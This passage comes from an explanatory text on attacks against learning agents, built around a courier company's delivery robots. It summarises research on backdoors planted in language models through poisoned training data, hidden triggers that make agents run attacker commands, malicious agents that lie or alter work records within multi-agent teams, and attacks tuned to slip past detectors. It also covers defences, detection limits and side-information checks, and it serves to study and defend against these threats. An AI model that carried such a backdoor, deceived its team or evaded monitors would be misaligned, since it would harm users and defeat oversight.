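The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with the model's size and the length of training. A simple argument suggests that $a$ should be 2. A well-trained model is near a minimum of the error, where a small change in the weights raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the change. If poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the damage should grow as $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the poison would leave a quarter of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the information, and in their mathematical model the exponent falls below 2. Small amounts of poison then do more damage than the simple argument predicts. The damage still depends on the poison's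 share of the data, so adding clean text dilutes the poison.

Backdoors seem to work differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models also received more clean text, because the researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

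The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. In both models, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, when an increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

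Souly and colleagues then checked whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using poisoned examples to create a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success.

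One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. If so, collecting more data does not protect a developer, and may even help the attacker by providing more places to insert poisoned data. These experiments did not include a routing policy, but if the result carried over, a courier company that grew from five robots to fifty could not count on the extra accurate logs to outweigh a fixed number of false ones.

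The figure of 250 documents should be treated with some caution, because producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of three sizes on text that contained 0.1 per cent poison, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries per prompt and counted a success if at least one try worked:

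| Model size (parameters) | Success, most effective trigger | Success, other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If $p$ is the chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1 - p)^{32}$. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a $p$ of about 8 per cent would produce a score of 92.7 per cent. Even that success rate is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times, since the attacker may need to succeed only once.

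All three models trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the table shows that larger models were more vulnerable to a given dose, but not how the necessary dose changes as the dataset grows. In a separate run with the less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, and the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once on just 1.4 per cent of prompts. The gibberish backdoor worked much better with a tenth as many documents. The two studies used different triggers, behaviours and training, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

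Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. If the robots had a similar backdoor, their operators would learn almost nothing about it from a week of punctual deliveries.

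### False observations and messages

An attacker who manipulates an observation can change behaviour at once, with no need to wait for a training run. Halder and colleagues recount earlier research in which changes too small for people to notice greatly altered a model's predictions. One proposed explanation is that models respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Suppose a robot's score for turning left is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

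$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

Each pixel contributes at most 0.0001, but together they may be enough to turn the robot left. On a real street, the attacker could not control each pixel so precisely, and could more easily redirect the robot with a few cardboard boxes.

The boxes affect a robot only while it can see them, unless it stores what it saw. A robot that marks the street as closed on its map may avoid it for the rest of the day. If the observation enters the logs, it can also influence the next policy. If the robots share a map, the error spreads to the others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that one compromised robot can feed false sensor data into a whole fleet's map, and that false obstacles can cause a chain of failures.

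Signatures prove who wrote a report but not that it is true, so they do not help against a lying sender. Security researchers use the term Byzantine agent for a group member that may behave arbitrarily. A Byzantine robot might tell one neighbour that Mill Street is blocked and another that it is clear. Both reports would carry valid signatures, and the neighbours would notice the contradiction only if they compared reports.

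In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) review 197 works on groups of language-model agents and trace how such manipulation spreads. Messages carry it from one agent to another, and shared state, such as a common memory, can bring it back after the original exchange has ended. Delegation can give it authority when a false claim reaches an agent with permission to act on it. An input that looks harmless on arrival may therefore cause damage several steps later.

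Yang and colleagues also warn against assuming that every failure in a group results from interaction. To tell whether one does, a researcher has to remove the relevant connection between the agents and see whether the failure remains. A robot that gets stuck because it misread a blocked street would get stuck even without the other four. But if all five avoid an open street because one of them reported it blocked, the failure depends on their messages.

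### One dishonest agent in a team

Experiments with teams of language-model agents have produced different results on how much damage one dishonest member can do. In the test environment Terrarium, Nakamura and colleagues had ten agents schedule meetings and scored the resulting timetable. The average score was 81.8 out of 100 without an attack and 81.7 with an adversarial agent in the team. It fell to 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 when an outside attacker poisoned the agents' communication once, twice and three times, respectively.

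The reported spread around these averages was 5 to 10 points, so most of the differences could be noise. Nakamura and colleagues also write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but a drop of 0.1 points does not support that. When discussing the results, they call the reductions not significant, although they point out that the score fell further with each additional poisoning.

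Laws and colleagues found much larger effects in the delegation experiments described in the previous section, where each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another. They tested five ways in which one malicious agent could make the team return a wrong answer:

| What the malicious agent did | Success, gpt-6.1-sol | Success, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
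| Rewrote the task before handing it on | 100% | 100% |
| Had an honest agent give the wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Handed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

The percentages cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent and the team had answered correctly without an attacker. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent in 69 to 74 per cent of the eligible runs. A false intermediate result therefore spoiled about a third of the answers that would otherwise have been right ($0.71 \times 0.46 \approx 0.33$).

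The Qwen figures are less certain because each attack was measured on only 19 to 25 runs. Without an attacker, the Qwen team solved 38 of its 100 runs, and the malicious agent saw the task in 50 to 66 per cent of those. A team that fails this often would probably have got some of those answers wrong even without an attack.

The perfect scores in the first row are also less alarming than they look. An agent that lies to the user would succeed just as well alone, so we learn little about teams from this result. The false intermediate result is more informative, because the attack works only if honest agents accept the error and carry it into the final answer. With gpt-6.1-sol, the honest agents still reached the right answer more than half the time.

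Planting a false intermediate result is less reliable for the attacker than having the malicious agent answer the user directly, but it is harder to detect. When the malicious agent answered directly, the gpt-6.1-sol runs took 0.4 times as long as normal, which a simple timer might catch. Runs with a false intermediate result took 0.9 times as long as normal, and the wrong answer could come from an honest agent.

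The structure of the tasks may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In the delegation test, a task has one answer and passes through one agent at a time, so any agent that holds it can spoil the answer. In the scheduling test, different agents control different meetings, and a lie may affect only a few of them. This explanation is a guess, because the models and attacks differed too. The delivery robots resemble the scheduling test during the day, when each robot chooses its own route and this limits the damage from one false report. At night they are closer to the delegation test, because all five depend on a single training run.

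### Attacks that alter nothing

An attacker can also manipulate an agent without changing any data, message or file. An opponent or a teammate can act within the rules and still lead the agent into situations it handles badly. Suppose the rival courier discovers that the robots stop whenever three people walk towards them side by side. Its staff could then delay the parcels by walking down Mill Street in threes all morning, even though the cameras would work correctly, the logs would be accurate and every signature would be valid.

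The attacker can find such weaknesses by training a policy of its own. Let $\pi_v$ be the victim's policy, which stays fixed, and let $\alpha$ be the attacker's. The attacker looks for

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\alpha, \pi_v)]$$

where $R$ is the attacker's total reward. Because the victim does not adapt, it is just another part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for its mistakes. Researchers call the result an adversarial policy.

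In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoids. In one game, the victim had to run past an opponent to reach a finish line. The adversarial opponent never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. The victim did better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it. The opponent had evidently won by showing the victim body positions that disrupted its movements, rather than by blocking its way.

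Those victims were only moderately good at their games, so researchers next attacked programs that play the board game Go, which the best programs play better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported an attack on KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, that eventually won more than 97 per cent of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The attacker was not good at Go but led KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

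Gleave's 2023 keynote abstract, *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI*, explains why this was unexpected. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, being strong should be almost the same as being hard to exploit. But a Go program trains mainly against copies of itself and may never meet the odd positions a hostile opponent would choose. Its high win rate measures how well it plays in the positions it usually reaches.

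In 2024, researchers tested three ways to defend Go programs: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original.

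An attacker can also influence what a victim learns, if the victim keeps learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe Model-Free Opponent Shaping, in which an agent plays many episodes against a learner and chooses its policy for each one by taking into account the learner's future behaviour. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They report that the shaping agent first rewarded cooperation. Once the learner cooperated consistently, the agent alternated between extortion and betrayal, and scored higher than it would have through mutual cooperation. It did not need to know how the learner updated its policy. Shaping is not always an attack, since in another game the same method steered a naive partner towards cooperation that benefited both.

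The effects of shaping can outlast the encounter, as those of poisoned logs do. If the rival's staff crowded Mill Street every day for a month and kept out of Church Lane, the depot would train on accurate records of a staged situation. The robots might still avoid Mill Street after the staff left. The company's standard for integrity is that the robots act as intended, so this is a loss of integrity even though a check for altered records would find nothing.

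Truthful messages can have the same effect, as Yang and colleagues note that accurate reports can lead a group to a false belief. For example, a compromised robot could report every blockage on Mill Street but never report when the street was clear. The other four robots would receive only true reports, but would conclude that the street was nearly always blocked.

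## When manipulation cannot be detected

If the rival's staff crowd Mill Street in person, the company will find nothing by checking for altered records. It might still detect the manipulation by comparing its logs with the council's street cameras and noticing that the crowd gathers only when a robot is coming. Whether a manipulation is detectable depends on the test and on what the tester can see, so calling it "undetectable" means little without specifying which tests are meant.

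### The tester's advantage

Suppose a tester has one record, $x$, and must decide whether it comes from normal operation or from a manipulated system. The record could be a single trip, a month of logs or a whole policy file. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of records in normal operation and $Q$ their distribution under manipulation. A test $T$ raises an alarm on some records and not on others. Its advantage is the gap between its two alarm rates:

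$$\text{Adv}(T) = \left|\Pr_{x \sim Q}[T(x) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr_{x \sim P}[T(x) = \text{alarm}]\right|$$

A test that is never wrong has an advantage of 1. A test that always raises an alarm catches every manipulation, but its advantage is 0 because it also flags every clean record.

No test can have an advantage greater than the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\text{Adv}(T) \le \text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

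The best possible test raises an alarm on exactly those records that are more probable under manipulation, and its advantage equals the distance.

Say the robots normally make a detour on 10 per cent of trips, and a manipulated policy raises this to 11 per cent. If the tester sees one trip and learns only whether the robot made a detour, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.10 - 0.11| + |0.90 - 0.89|\right) = 0.01$$

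A tester who starts by giving manipulation a 50 per cent chance will then guess correctly at most 50.5 per cent of the time.

### Three claims behind one word

Sometimes "undetectable" means that the two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is 0. Neither a faster computer nor more records of the same kind will help then, and the tester has to look at something other than those records.

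Cryptographers usually mean something weaker: the distributions may differ, perhaps completely, but no efficient test can tell them apart. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, a number that measures the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. The definition requires every such test to have a negligible advantage, which means that as $n$ grows the advantage eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other fraction of this form. Trying every possible key would reveal the difference, but would take far too long. Claims of this kind, like the security of digital signatures, rest on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

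In its weakest sense, "undetectable" means only that current tests miss the difference between a manipulated model and a clean one, and a better test may still find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that most earlier research on backdoors used the word in this loose way, which led to a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and detectors.

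### How many trips a tester needs

Whenever the distributions differ at all, a tester with unlimited time can tell them apart by collecting enough independent records. Stein's lemma gives the rate. Fix the false-alarm rate anywhere between 0 and 1, and let $\beta_n$ be the lowest miss rate that any test can then achieve with $n$ records. As $n$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \beta_n \to -D(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

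The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With $n$ records, the miss rate is roughly $e^{-nD}$, so a tester needs about $\ln(1/\beta)/D$ records to bring it down to $\beta$.

For a detour rate that moves from 10 to 11 per cent,

$$D = 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.11} + 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.89} \approx 0.000525$$

Achieving a miss rate of 1 per cent then takes $4.605 / 0.000525$, or about 8,800 trips. If the monitored rate moves to 20 per cent instead, $D$ is about 0.0367 and 126 trips are enough. This shift is ten times as large and takes about a seventieth of the data to detect.

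The false-alarm rate does not appear in the formula because its effect fades as $n$ grows, but it still matters at these sample sizes:

| Detour rate under manipulation | Trips needed, by Stein's lemma | Trips needed with 5% false alarms (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | about 8,800 | about 14,900 |
| 20% | about 126 | about 203 |

Suppose the five robots make 100 trips a day in total and the company accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The company then needs about two days of trips for a 99 per cent chance of detecting the larger change, and about five months for the smaller one. An attacker who makes the smaller change and stops after a week will probably go undetected, because the chance of detection by then is only about 23 per cent.

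Real trips are also less informative than the calculation assumes. A burst water main sends all five robots on detours at once, so their trips are not independent. The company also has to know the normal detour rate. If the start of the school term can raise that rate by a percentage point, the company cannot distinguish the attack from the school term by counting detours, however long it counts.

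However, the tester can look at more than the overall rate. Suppose the extra detours all occur on deliveries to one address, which receives 2 per cent of the parcels. The detour rate for that address has to rise from 10 to 60 per cent to raise the overall rate by one point. By the same formula, nine deliveries to that address would be enough to detect the increase, and the robots make nine in about 450 trips. But the tester has to know which address to check. A backdoor is the hardest case, because its trigger may never come up in a test.

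### Measurements that fit a normal run

Engineers who study control systems, such as power grids and water networks, have worked out when an attack leaves no trace in the measurements. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, model such a system with linear equations. Its state $x$ consists of quantities such as positions, pressures and speeds, and its measurements $y$ depend on the state. An attack is a signal $u$ that changes the state, the measurements or both. Write $y(x_0, u, t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the system starts in state $x_0$ under attack $u$. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, such that

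$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The measurements under attack are exactly those that an undisturbed system would produce from a different initial state. This is the deterministic case of the claim that the data are identical.

Suppose the depot tracks a robot only by its reported position, and an attacker adds 50 metres to every report. The reports then match those of a robot that had not been attacked but started 50 metres further up the street. A static monitor, which checks each measurement separately, would miss even a much cruder attack that made the robot appear to jump across town between two reports, as long as both positions were on the map. A dynamic monitor, which also accounts for how fast a robot can move, would detect the jump but not the constant 50-metre shift.

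The depot might try a test signal, such as an order to move forward ten metres. The reported position would also move forward ten metres, so the depot would learn nothing. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in all the linear systems they study, a test signal cannot make an undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker does not know the signal. Test signals do expose weaker attacks, such as replay attacks, because the old measurements that the attacker plays back do not respond to a new order.

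The equations also determine the smallest number of state variables and measurements an attacker must control for an undetectable attack to exist, so a designer can compare sensor layouts before building anything. Identifying the attacked component is harder than detecting the attack. If an undetectable attack on two components exists, then the defender cannot trace some attack on a single component to that component, even if it is obvious that an attack is happening.

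These are worst-case results, in which the attacker knows the equations and the full state of the system at every moment and has unlimited computing power. The examples are simulations, including one of stealing water from a reservoir in a water network. A power grid or a robot's motor controller may behave almost linearly near its usual operating point, so the theory is useful there, but it does not cover a neural network that chooses streets. Random noise makes matters worse for the defender, because any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and attackers can also disguise their signals as noise.

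### Illusions that match the statistics

Learning agents usually work in environments where chance plays a part, which gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection. Suppose Mill Street is blocked on a third of mornings, and an attacker controls a robot's camera. The camera shows a clear street whenever the street is blocked, and a blocked street on half of the mornings when it is clear. The robot still sees a blocked street on a third of mornings, so its camera record looks normal, even though the picture is accurate on only a third of mornings.

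*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines a perfect illusory attack as one that changes what the agent observes but leaves its whole history of observations and actions with the same distribution as without the attack. The paper also defines a looser version, the $\varepsilon$-illusory attack, which does as much harm as possible while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of normal and attacked histories at or below $\varepsilon$.

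A limit on the divergence is also a limit on every detector. If a test has false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$, then

$$\alpha \ln \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \ln \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, no detector can catch more than about 21 per cent of attacked episodes. Pooling ten independent episodes raises the total divergence to 1 and the limit to about 71 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0$, a detector flags attacked episodes no more often than normal ones, however long it waits.

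Avoiding detection limits how much damage an attacker can do. In a one-step example, an attack that ignored detection reduced the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0, while the perfect illusory attack reduced it only to 1/6. A detector can therefore limit the damage even if it never catches an attacker, as long as the attacker is trying to avoid detection.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested learned attacks on four standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the victims a detector trained on normal episodes and set to raise false alarms 3 per cent of the time. The detector caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the $\varepsilon$-illusory ones. Hardening the policy helped little when the attacker could make large changes to the observations. Two common hardening methods improved performance under attack by averages of 15 and 8 per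 cent.

The experimental claim is weaker than the mathematical one. The researchers matched $\varepsilon$ to the measured sensitivity of the detector in each task, so the attacks were tuned to get past that detector, and another detector might have caught them. Ten volunteers who watched short videos of two of the tasks found the earlier attacks suspicious, but their answers for $\varepsilon$-illusory attacks did not differ significantly from those for normal videos. With so few volunteers, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

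The theory also relies on the assumption that the victim gets no separate reward signal once it is in use. A delivery robot sent down a blocked street will arrive late, and the customer will know. To keep the manipulation hidden, the attacker would also have to control every later observation and the company's delivery records.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If a company lets a contractor train its policy, the contractor can plant a backdoor whose triggers only the contractor knows. Goldwasser and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their setting, the attacker delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly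 trained one.

They prove two results, which differ in what the tester may look at:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can use | The classifier's answers to any queries | The weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Two types of simple network that learn from random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard |
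| What an outsider learns from a triggered input | Nothing that helps to trigger another input | Enough to trigger any other input |

In the black-box case, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier disagree. Passing a million test deliveries would therefore give the company no evidence about whether such a backdoor exists. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who opens the file, because the proof does not cover that case.

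The white-box result is more surprising because the tester can read everything, but it covers far fewer models. Both types of network it covers have one hidden layer, whereas a modern network has many, and its developers adjust all the weights throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

In both white-box examples, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The company would therefore need proof that the contractor ran the right program on the right logs, and also assurance that it did not tamper with the random numbers.

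A company cannot count on further training to remove a hidden backdoor. Training could make a backdoor fade by changing the network's weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. The company would, however, notice that its network had stopped learning.

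The results also affect claims of robustness. Suppose a training method is guaranteed to produce classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If a backdoor for that method is undetectable, an attacker can supply a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from one the method produced, even though a small change to any input fools it. A company can therefore trust the guarantee only if it trusts whoever ran the training.

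These theorems hold only if the attacker controls more than some of the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the attacker's triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises them too. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way, even if the attacker has a secret key.

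Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of numbers. One rule was easy to learn, and ordinary training fails on the other. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models learned the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. For the hard rule, both accuracies stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. Attackers and defenders also came within two percentage points of each other on three published backdoor attacks.

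The defender in these experiments had labelled examples of the triggers. Getting them may be the hardest part, because a company that has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from. Kaneko tried an existing search method that looks for triggers by examining the model. The examples it produced worked as well as perfectly labelled ones when the trigger was made up of one or two strings of text, but most attempts failed when the trigger required ten strings together. The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice that a backdoor exists.

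If Kaneko is right, an outsider who can only mislabel some of the depot's data cannot achieve cryptographic secrecy, but a contractor who supplies the finished policy might. The theorem does not cover an outsider who also designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. This gap matters for the robots because someone who can stage events in the street influences both what the logs contain and how the company scores them.

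### Harmless-looking data that carry a trait

Training data can also change a model's behaviour even when it contains nothing a reader would object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 on what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as a continuation of a list of numbers. They then trained a related model, the student, on the numbers. The student sometimes acquired the trait and would enthusiastically name cats as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentioned them.

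The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a small open Gemma model. These systems are more realistic than the networks in the cryptographic proofs, but the experiments support only the weakest of the three claims. A person who reads the numbers sees nothing wrong, yet the numbers must differ statistically from an ordinary teacher's, or the student could not have learned about cats from them.

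Training a student is one way to test the data. Suppose, using invented figures, that students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers choose cats 60 per cent of the time, and students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers do so 10 per cent of the time. A tester who trains one student, asks it once for its favourite animal and raises an alarm if it says "cat" has an advantage of 0.5. The two distributions of training data must therefore be at least 0.5 apart, by the inequality at the start of this section. A company can run this test by training a trial model before it updates the real one. The trial model should be as similar as possible to the real one, and the company has to think of the right question.

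It is still unclear how general the effect is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect depends on how a developer trains the student as well as on the data. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

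### Side information and training records

No one has proved that an attacker could plant a perfectly hidden backdoor in a routing policy like the robots'. The strongest theorems concern linear systems and simple classifiers, and the experiments on large language models show that particular inspections fail. But a company has to decide what to do about a contractor it doesn't trust without waiting for a proof.

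One way to detect such an attack is to check data that the attacker does not control. Adding data never reduces the distance between the distributions of observations with and without the attack, and can increase that distance from 0 to nearly 1. In the Mill Street example, the robot's camera record looks normal. Suppose the council has a reliable camera in the same street. Without an attack, the two cameras always agree. Under the attack, they disagree on two mornings in three, so a single comparison has an advantage of 2/3. If the mornings are independent, the chance that ten comparisons all miss the attack is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000.

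Knowing the starting point can have a similar effect in a control system. An attacker can add 50 metres to every position report without being detected only if the depot does not know where the robot began. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies how this knowledge helps a defender. Some otherwise undetectable attacks depend on passing off one starting state as another, and a trusted record of where the robot parked overnight would expose the false reports. The record would not help if the depot measured only the distances between robots and the attacker displaced all five by the same amount.

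Side information has to come from a source the attacker cannot reach, and more of the same data may not be enough. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents may be able to coordinate in ways that look just like innocent interaction, even to an overseer who sees every message.

For a policy trained by a contractor, the useful side information is a trustworthy record of the training. The contractor can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a particular program on particular data. Because of the white-box result, the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: the client supplies the numbers, the contractor proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of which is honest, generate them together. This takes the contractor considerably more work than ordinary training. The approach also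 suits only a client that knows exactly which program it wants run. A company that hires a contractor for its expertise cannot specify the correct program in advance.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods can be applied to a model without first checking it for a backdoor. They remove any backdoor that is there and do little harm if there is none.

The simplest method is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. If the attacker's trigger is a very small change, the noise masks it. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this works only when the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

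Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness of averaging a model's answers over inputs near a suspicious one. An attacker who cares about one particular input can make the backdoor give wrong answers for everything near it, so the average is wrong too, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. The paper instead proposes asking the model about inputs far from the suspicious one and working out the answer from those.

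The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ (so that they wrap round, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and use the identity

$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program does all three calculations, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most about 45 per cent. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

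The inputs that trigger a backdoor are not scattered at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues choose their queries more carefully. For a quantity that depends almost linearly on the inputs, they draw two points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input. Each point, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input, and the model is very probably right about it. Extending the line through the two answers gives an estimate for the suspicious input. They repeat this several times and take the median. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features.

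The final answer will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, however the attacker built the model. This guarantee requires the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the company can check with a random sample. The main assumption is that the true answers follow a simple pattern and that the company knows which kind. The paper proves results for answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. It also assumes a known distribution of inputs, which is uniform in the linear and yes-or-no cases.

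Even for linear functions, the basic method needs a very accurate original model. With $n$ features, guaranteeing a final error of at most $\delta$ requires that model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. If the robots' travel time depended linearly on 30 features, guaranteeing an answer to within one minute would require a model accurate to a tenth of a second. The paper's improved method tolerates somewhat larger errors if the noise in the true data is harmless, and it prevents an attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down.

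Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems. A courier company might be able to use them for a simple estimate of travel time. It has no comparable guarantee for its routing policy, because the choice between left, right, straight on and waiting depends on crowds, closures and battery charge in ways that nobody has shown to be close to linear.

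## Availability: keeping the agents working

An attacker who cannot read the robots' data or alter their policy may still stop them from delivering parcels. In a presentation at NIST, Vassilev described an availability attack as one that disrupts "timely and reliable access" to a model. That definition is too narrow for the robots, because they can all be running without delivering anything.

A more useful measure is the share of the team's normal work that still gets done. If $W$ is the number of parcels the team delivers on time in a day, its level of service under attack is

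$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{attack}]}{\mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{no attack}]}$$

If the team normally delivers 100 parcels on time but delivers only 60 during an attack, service is at 60 per cent, even if every robot stays on all day. If one robot breaks down and the other four take over its parcels, uptime falls to 80 per cent but service may stay at 100 per cent. The company should also track how long each delivery takes, since a parcel that is a minute late has the same effect on $W$ as one that never arrives.

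### Delays and queues

An attacker can reduce service by dropping or delaying messages. A report that Mill Street is blocked is useless if it arrives after the street has cleared. Dropping work is even simpler. In the delegation experiments by Laws and colleagues, the task usually reached the malicious agent in about two thirds of runs with gpt-6.1-sol. An agent that discarded every task it received would have stopped about two thirds of the work with almost no effort. But the user would soon notice the missing answer, so a careful attacker may prefer to slow the work down.

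Delays can build up without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human for confirmation. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests delayed the replies and added to the congestion. A Stanford CIS commentary noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an operator might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

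Suppose the courier company has grown to a hundred robots, and one dispatcher answers their questions at an average rate of $\mu = 60$ an hour. If questions arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, a standard queueing model gives the average time from question to reply:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The average wait is two minutes at 30 questions an hour and ten minutes at 54. Above 60, the dispatcher never catches up. An attacker who uses cardboard boxes to provoke 24 extra questions an hour, raising the rate from 30 to 54, can make every robot in the fleet wait five times as long on average.

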